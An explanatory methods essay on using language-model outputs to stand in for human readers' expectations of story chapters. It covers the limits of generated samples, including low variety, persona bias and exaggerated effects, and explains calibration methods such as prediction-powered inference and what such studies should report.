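In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt asked for a "1500 word potential" story and named the nationality. The 11,800 stories contain many local symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but mostly share one plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds that its people have lost touch with their traditions, and brings them together, often with a festival. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", and of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines".

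The homecoming plot suits some countries better than others. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot, in which the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. A sample of homecomings would make such a story look surprising, although Norwegian readers have known it since childhood. Generated stories about Palestinians and Israelis also tend to end in festivals, shared artworks or friendship, with the war in the background.

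The study used one small model and one prompt, and the researchers ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. They read the stories for four countries closely, sampled the rest, and had no matching set of human stories. Still, the result shows that naming a country can change a story's setting without changing its plot. To test for this in another model, a researcher can replace all names, places and national symbols with neutral ones and ask readers from the countries concerned to identify the story meant for their country. If they do no better than chance, the prompt has changed only surface details.

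### Average readers and invented people

Fong and colleagues' prompt opens with "You are an average reader". Readers don't normally write chapters, so this sentence may not change what the model writes. Running the same prompt without it, and again with "You are a novelist", would show whether it has any effect. Even if it does, fifty texts written in the role of one average reader don't represent the range of expectations among fifty different readers.

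The usual alternative is to describe many different readers to the model, such as a retired nurse who loves crime novels or a student who dislikes them. The evidence that such personas help is weak. In the experiments that Binz and colleagues collected, demographic details hardly changed how well models predicted individual responses. Persona answers can also keep the model's tone. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that they were worded more positively than real people's answers, with an average happiness score of 5.99 against 5.60.

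Answers generated with personas can also match the total variance of human answers but divide it wrongly within and between demographic groups. Suppose that real readers' expectations have a variance of 1.5 within groups and 0.5 between the groups' averages, or 2 in total. If the model turns each persona description into a stereotype, its answers might have a variance of 0.5 within groups and 1.5 between them. The total is still 2, but the sample makes the groups look far more different than they are and hides most of the disagreement inside each one. Researchers should therefore compare the variance within groups and the variance between groups separately with those of human answers.

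In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) gave people and GPT-4o nearly the same task of editing summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience such as children watching television. Software tried to learn their preferences from earlier edits. When GPT-4o simulated the editors, the software improved after one example but not after that. Gröner and Chiou concluded that learning from people's edits brought no benefit.

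GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easy to learn. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people, who often just deleted sentences. Uniform participants also make results look more certain, because halving the standard deviation narrows the error bars as much as quadrupling the number of participants.

The human half of the study is weak, however. Only 30 people remained after exclusions, with 8 to 13 for each version of the software, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. One version did show a significant improvement, but the researchers distrusted this result because its users seemed tired. They also excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of these people may have been doing the minimum, as real participants often do. If so, the published comparison understates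 how much people differ from the simulation. The conclusions held with less strict exclusions.

### Ways to widen the sample

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to try, but it does little for post-trained models. D K and Hatzel varied it from 0.2 to 1 for three training stages of a small OLMo model. The versions with preference training hardly changed, but the version with only fine-tuning did. At a temperature of 0.2, the method rated that version's two stories for a prompt as closer to each other than to a rival candidate 99% of the time, and at 1 this fell to 77%. Temperatures above 1 might widen the range further, but they also produce the incoherent text described earlier.

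D K and Hatzel also showed each model all the stories that models had already written for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they remained much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. This method also means that an event's frequency in the sample no longer reflects how strongly readers expect it. If readers are 90% sure that the couple will marry, about 45 of 50 independent continuations should contain a wedding. A model that must avoid earlier continuations may produce one wedding and 49 unlikely alternatives.

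Base models restore much of the lost variety, and their samples at least come from the probabilities learned from human text. They also produce incoherent text and, in OLMo's case, too much conflict. D K and Hatzel left out the small OLMo base model because its stories made no sense and ignored the length limit. Base models may do better at continuing novels, because a long opening gives them more guidance than a one-line prompt.

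If developers publish a model's intermediate training stages, a version with fine-tuning but no preference training is worth trying. In the *New Yorker* test, this version's variance in style across stories was 0.84 times the authors', closer than at any other stage, but its typical style was further from theirs than the base model's was. This stage is also not a safe choice for every model. One of the Olmo 3 versions tested by Karouzos and colleagues was trained on answers from just two other models, and it lost 62% of its variety at fine-tuning, averaged over 15 kinds of task.

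Using several models adds less variety than might be expected. In *StoryScope*, the average profiles of the five models were 4.3 units apart on average, and 6.6 units from the human profile. Individual stories were much more spread out, at about 27 units from their own model's average, and human stories were about 33 units from theirs. Roughly calculated, pooling the five models would raise the variance by only about 1%, while the variance of human stories is nearly 50% higher than that of a single model's. These figures cover stories from thousands of prompts. One model's stories differ less when they all answer the same prompt, so pooling should add proportionally more variety there.

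A second model still helps identify habits specific to one model. Russell and colleagues found that events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source, while GPT's stories rely on gossip to move the plot. If a real chapter looks unexpectedly dramatic next to Claude's continuations but not next to GPT's, the difference probably comes from Claude's habits rather than from the chapter.

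Varying the prompts also widens a sample, but the researcher then decides how varied it is, as with Wilkens's invented author biographies. Varied prompts suit a study of what different kinds of readers expect, provided that the mix of descriptions in the prompts matches the real audience.

The last option is to ask for a range of answers at once. Verbalized sampling, a 2025 method that D K and Hatzel cite but did not test, has the model list several answers with a probability for each. Suppose it lists a wedding (happiness 5, probability 0.6), a quiet afternoon (3, 0.3) and a funeral (1, 0.1). The expected happiness is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4, and the variance is 0.6 × 1² + 0.3 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.8. Weighting the three answers equally, as if they were ordinary continuations, would wrongly give a mean of 3. The list includes a funeral, which fifty separate continuations might have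 missed, but the mean and variance are reliable only if 0.1 is a sensible probability for it.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing only how the model generates text cannot restore the lost variety. But they tested just one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning, which left variety almost unchanged on most tasks. Asking the model for a list of outcomes with probabilities may work better. To test this, a researcher could ask readers for their own probabilities of a wedding, a quiet afternoon and a funeral, and check whether the model's list is widest for the chapters that leave readers most unsure.

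## Correcting model-based estimates with human answers

A researcher who has asked readers about some chapters can use their answers to correct the model's estimates as well as check them. Suppose an online platform wants to know how happy readers expect the next chapter to be, on average across 1,100 chapters. A model can write continuations for all of them, but the platform can afford to survey readers on only 100. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to proceed.

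In validate-then-simulate, the researcher compares the model's answers with readers' answers on the 100 chapters, judges the agreement good enough and uses the model's figures for the other 1,000 without correction. In simulate-then-validate, she uses the model only to decide which questions are worth asking and bases every conclusion on people's answers. In statistical calibration, she combines both sets of answers by measuring the model's average error on the 100 chapters and removing it from the final estimate.

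Using a model's answers in place of human ones, without correction, makes most sense where nobody can ask the readers, such as those of 1930, or where the questionnaire would be too long for anyone to finish. It is also reasonable to expect a model that matched readers on a platform's last 200 chapters to do about as well on the next one. Further training can improve predictions for new studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for unseen studies were 36% better aligned with the distributions of human answers.

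Hullman and colleagues object that a model whose answers resemble human answers in one setting may not do so in another. Substituting model answers for human ones is safe only if the model has not trained on the study's material and its errors do not distort the quantity the study estimates. The second condition is very hard to establish without the human answers that the model was supposed to replace. A researcher looking for a 2-point difference on a 5-point scale can tolerate some error, but she still has to know that it is well below 2 points.

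Using a model to plan studies carries less risk, because a mistake wastes a study instead of producing a false conclusion. Human pilot studies are usually small and noisy, whereas researchers can use a model to compare forty versions of an opening with little effort and then test the top five on people. However, people will never see a good opening that the model ranks low. Most effects in social science are also small, so a slight bias in the model can change which versions rank highest. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects.

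### Simulated experiments compared with real ones

In the largest test of substitution, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. Where the original study found no significant effect, the simulations produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

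Given these figures, a significant simulated result is almost no evidence that an effect exists, because the models produced one about as often when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. Even with the most favourable pair of rates, 81% for real effects and 68% for null ones, a researcher who gave her hypothesis a 50% chance before the simulation should raise that to only 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.68) = 54% after a significant result.

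Cui and colleagues point out that the simulated data may be less noisy, in which case some of the "false" effects could be real ones that the original samples were too small to detect. But a model whose answers vary too little also produces narrow confidence intervals, whether or not the effect is real. Hullman and colleagues report that the success rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

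A second large study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had more encouraging results. It used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as good as that of human forecasters. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the correlation was also high for experiments still unpublished at the model's training cutoff.

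The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation stays the same if the model doubles every effect. In a commentary on the published version of the study, the economist Bickley says GPT-4 did roughly that. A model can therefore be good at choosing the stronger of two treatments and still predict a moderate effect where the real one is negligible. This supports using models for planning, especially since forecasts that combined the model with people were more accurate than either alone. Halving every simulated effect and treating the result as data is not justified, because the model exaggerated effects by a factor of about two in one collection of experiments and up to three in the other. Measuring that factor in a new study requires human answers.

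### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a language model given a person's earlier answers and asked to respond as that person. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were 75% accurate on average. Random answers scored 63%, and people in an earlier study scored 82% at reproducing their own answers. Twins given only demographic details did about as well as those given the full record. The correlation between people and their twins, computed across people for each outcome, averaged only 0.20.

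The twins' average answers were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations for a typical outcome. The average answer of n randomly chosen people has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, which equals 0.35 when n is about 8 (Peng and colleagues round this to 10). So a large panel of twins estimated the population's average answer about as accurately as a survey of eight to ten people would. Adding more twins does not reduce the error, because they all share it.

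*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how accuracy can be high when the correlation is so low. If most people answer a question with a 4, a program that predicts 4 for everyone will be nearly right about most people without using any information about them. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the twin study and three other collections of simulated answers. In the twin study, the models' average answer to each question had a correlation of 0.77 with the human average. When the researchers subtracted the human average from every answer, the models explained only 2% to 11% of the remaining differences between people in the four collections. Giving everyone the average of the other participants' answers, which uses no information about the individual, was more accurate than the model in all four. This does not prove the models useless, because that baseline needs human answers to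 the same question, which a purely simulated study lacks.

Little of this failure is due to people's inconsistency. When participants in one collection answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variance in their personal differences was stable. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained 2.2% to 3.4% of the personal differences in the twin studies, against 4.4% for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers widened the spread of its answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but made it worse at predicting who would answer what. A model sample can therefore have the right spread but assign answers to the wrong people. A model trained on 170 of the experiments that Kolluri and colleagues collected explained only 1.8% of personal differences in the other 40.

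In research on stories, a model may be useful for comparing readers' average expectations across chapters but poor at predicting how expectations differ from reader to reader.

### Adding the average gap

Calibration does not require the model to be accurate. Call a chapter labelled if readers have stated what they expect to follow it. Let H be the readers' average over the labelled chapters, M_lab the model's average over the same chapters, and M_rest the model's average over all the others. The basic correction is

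corrected average = M_rest + (H − M_lab).

The term in brackets is the average gap between people and the model. Suppose the model's continuations have an average valence of 3.4 over the 1,000 unlabelled chapters and 3.5 over the 100 labelled ones, and readers expected an average of 3.1 for the labelled chapters. The gap is 3.1 − 3.5 = −0.4, so the corrected average is 3.4 − 0.4 = 3.0.

If the researcher chose the labelled chapters at random, M_lab and M_rest both estimate the model's average over all such chapters. Over many repetitions of the study they cancel, leaving the readers' average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is wrong about every chapter, though a bad model makes it less precise.

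The correction can also be written as

corrected average = H − λ(M_lab − M_rest), with λ = 1.

In this form, the researcher starts from the readers' answers and adjusts for luck in the draw. The labelled chapters happened to be ones for which the model expected slightly happier continuations than for the rest (3.5 against 3.4), so the readers' 3.1 is probably a little too high as well. Subtracting the full 0.1 is too much, however. In the survey by Fong and colleagues, a difference of 0.1 between the model's averages went with a difference of only 0.057 between the readers'. A method called prediction-powered inference therefore chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For n labelled and N unlabelled chapters, the best value is

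λ = b × N / (N + n),

where b is the slope from regressing the readers' averages on the model's. With b = 0.57, n = 100 and N = 1,000, λ is 0.52 and the corrected average is 3.05.

### How much the model adds

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(σ² / n) × [1 − R² × N / (N + n)],

where σ² is the variance of readers' averages from chapter to chapter and R² the share of it that the model's averages explain. Readers alone would give σ²/n. Dividing n by the expression in square brackets therefore gives the number of labelled chapters that would be equally precise without a model. With the survey's R² of 0.37 for valence, the brackets come to 1 − 0.37 × 0.91 = 0.66, so 100 labelled chapters are worth about 150.

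The next table continues the example, assuming that readers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 across chapters.

| Estimate | Expected valence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 chapters | 3.40 | 3.35 to 3.45 |
| Readers alone, 100 chapters | 3.10 | 2.94 to 3.26 |
| Basic correction (λ = 1) | 3.00 | 2.85 to 3.15 |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.52) | 3.05 | 2.92 to 3.18 |

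The model alone has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval reflects only the number of chapters and leaves out the model's error. The basic correction removes the bias but is barely more precise than the readers alone, equivalent to about 105 labelled chapters. It gives the model full weight, which adds almost as much noise as it removes. Choosing λ well matters more here than adding chapters. Even with unlimited model scores, the equivalent number of labelled chapters could not exceed 100 / (1 − 0.37), or about 159.

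A better predictor helps far more. The table applies the same formula to the two methods that Fong and colleagues compared with readers' answers.

| Model's method and feature | R² | What 100 labelled chapters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, arousal | 0.30 | 138 |
| Continuations, valence | 0.37 | 151 |
| Direct elicitation, arousal | 0.58 | 212 |
| Direct elicitation, valence | 0.76 | 324 |

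Direct elicitation may partly repeat the mood of the current chapter, but this does not harm calibration, which needs only a score that predicts readers' answers, whatever the reason. The continuations explained less than 1% of the variation in readers' uncertainty, however, so combining them with 100 labelled chapters would give at most the precision of 101 labelled chapters alone.

For novels that vary less in mood than the survey's stories, R² might be 0.23, and 100 labelled chapters with model predictions added would be about as informative as 126 labelled chapters alone. Gains in other fields have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, and a study of two social surveys in which the gain was at most 14%. By the formula above, the first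 result corresponds to an R² of about 0.12. The difference is partly because individual decisions are harder to predict than averages over several readers.

Whether the gain in precision is worthwhile depends on the cost of generating text and recruiting people. Generating 50 continuations for each of 1,100 chapters produces 55,000 chapters, but adds only as much precision as labelling about 50 more. Fong and colleagues covered 200 chapters with 263 people, so labelling another 50 would take about 66 people, which many researchers would find simpler. Direct elicitation is much cheaper than generating continuations, so it is easier to justify. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between people and predictions.

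### What the correction assumes

The labelled chapters must represent the rest. Suppose that half of the chapters are short and half are long, and that the model's scores are too high by 0.4 points on short chapters and by 0.8 on long ones. If the researcher labels only short chapters to save readers' time, she subtracts 0.4 when the average error is 0.6, so the corrected average is still 0.2 too high, however many short chapters she labels.

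The sample need not be uniform as long as the researcher knows each chapter's chance of selection. If she labels romances at twice the rate of other genres, she can give each labelled romance half the weight. Design-based supervised learning, a related method that Hullman and colleagues describe, works this way.

The people surveyed also need to represent the platform's readers. If the survey reaches only students, the correction moves the estimate towards what students expect, even if most of the readers are retired. Some methods reweight such convenience samples, but they need a correct model of either who took part or how people answer.

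The model must not have learned from the labelled answers, and the researcher must not use the same answers to choose the prompt and to measure the gap. The researcher can choose the prompt on a random half of the labelled chapters and measure the gap on the other half. The corrected average stays unbiased even if the model has memorised some of the novels, because memorised novels are as common, on average, in a random sample as among the rest.

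Even when all these conditions hold, the method is right only on average over many samples, and the estimate from any one sample can be far off. With ten labelled chapters, the estimated gap between the model's answers and the human answers is very uncertain.

The correction also applies only to the average over all chapters. Subtracting 0.4 from each chapter's score would not make the individual scores right, because the model's error varies with the mood of the chapter. To correct single chapters, a researcher can fit a line to the labelled chapters, like the lines from the survey, and use it to convert the model's scores. This helps only if the line also describes the remaining chapters reasonably well, and a line fitted to romances may not do so for thrillers.

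### Using model-derived expectations in a regression

Many studies want expectations in order to explain something else, such as votes or the decision to read on. Let r be what readers expect of a chapter's arousal, m the average of the model's continuations, and suppose that

interest = a + βr + other influences.

If the researcher uses m in place of r, and m is unrelated to the other influences, the estimated slope is β multiplied by the slope of r on m. In the survey, the slope of r on m was 0.56 for arousal, so a true effect of 0.20 would be estimated as about 0.11. Statisticians call this attenuation. Generating more continuations removes only the attenuation caused by sampling noise. The rest remains because the model's predictions differ from readers' expectations.

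In principle, the researcher can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 0.56, or by converting m into a prediction of r with a line fitted to labelled chapters. The line must include every other predictor in the regression, and her confidence interval must account for the uncertainty in the line. When Fong and colleagues controlled for the mood of the current chapter, the slope for arousal fell to 0.32, so a true effect of 0.20 should have appeared as about 0.06. They found 0.15 with the continuations and 0.20 with readers' own statements. The excess over 0.06 may be chance, or the 0.20 may be too small because single answers are noisy. The continuations may also carry information about other things that make people want to read on, in which case dividing by 0.32 would make an overestimate larger.

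Fong and colleagues warn about this last possibility. A story that leads readers to expect more excitement usually leads them to expect more conflict and danger too, so the slope for expected arousal includes the effects of any such expectations that the regression leaves out. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because rewriting a story to change one expectation changes others too.

An error in one predictor can also inflate the effect of another. Suppose that only expectations affect interest, with β = 0.20, and that readers' expectations follow 0.3 × the model's average + 0.5 × the current chapter's arousal. Regressing interest on the two measures will give coefficients of 0.06 for the model's average and 0.10 for the current chapter. The researcher would conclude that the chapter people have just read matters more than what they expect, although the chapter affects interest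 only through their expectations.

When the model's estimates are used as the outcome variable rather than as a predictor, random error mainly widens the confidence intervals, but error that differs between groups biases the comparison. Suppose a study asks whether readers expect happier chapters from romances than from thrillers, with equal numbers of each. If the model is 0.2 points too high for romances and 0.2 too low for thrillers, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference is 0.4 points too large. High accuracy gives little protection against bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Calibration can correct such comparisons if people have labelled enough chapters of each genre.

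Simulated respondents also tend to be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that in three American surveys, simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Raising the temperature or adding life stories weakened these correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. If simulated readers behave the same way, a study that used them would overstate the link between being a romance fan and expecting a happy ending, and adding noise would hide the error without correcting it.

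### What a study should report

Anyone judging such a study first needs to know which quantity it estimates and for whom. Researchers need to compare model estimates with human answers separately for average expectations across chapters, the range of expectations for one chapter, and differences between readers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and found that 35 tested only averages.

Researchers should state whether the model replaced people, helped to plan the study or supplied data for a calibrated estimate. If it helped with planning, they should also report how many designs, prompts and models they tried and dropped. Hullman and colleagues suggest publishing this information with the final human results, so that the field can learn how well such screening works.

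For the comparison with people, a useful report would include:

- how the researchers chose the labelled texts and recruited the readers, with the numbers of each and any unequal chances of selection
- the estimates from readers alone, from the model alone and after correction, each with its interval, and the value of λ
- the slope, constant and R² of readers' answers on the model's scores, along with the reliability of the readers' averages
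- the same R² for a simple rival, such as the mood of the current chapter, or the average human answer if the study claims to predict individuals
- the average gap for each genre or group that the study compares.

Reporting the human-only estimate, even when a more precise one is available, lets readers see whether the model changed the conclusion or only narrowed the interval.

Researchers should record the exact model version, the dates of use, the prompt, the temperature, the number of continuations and the program that scored them. They should also record the model's training cutoff and the date each text became public. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people. Only one of those studies, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested the model on new scenarios against human predictions. Bickley adds that companies can change or retire a model without notice, which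 can make a study impossible to repeat. Publishing the continuations and their scores with the readers' anonymised answers would let others recompute the correction after the model is no longer available.
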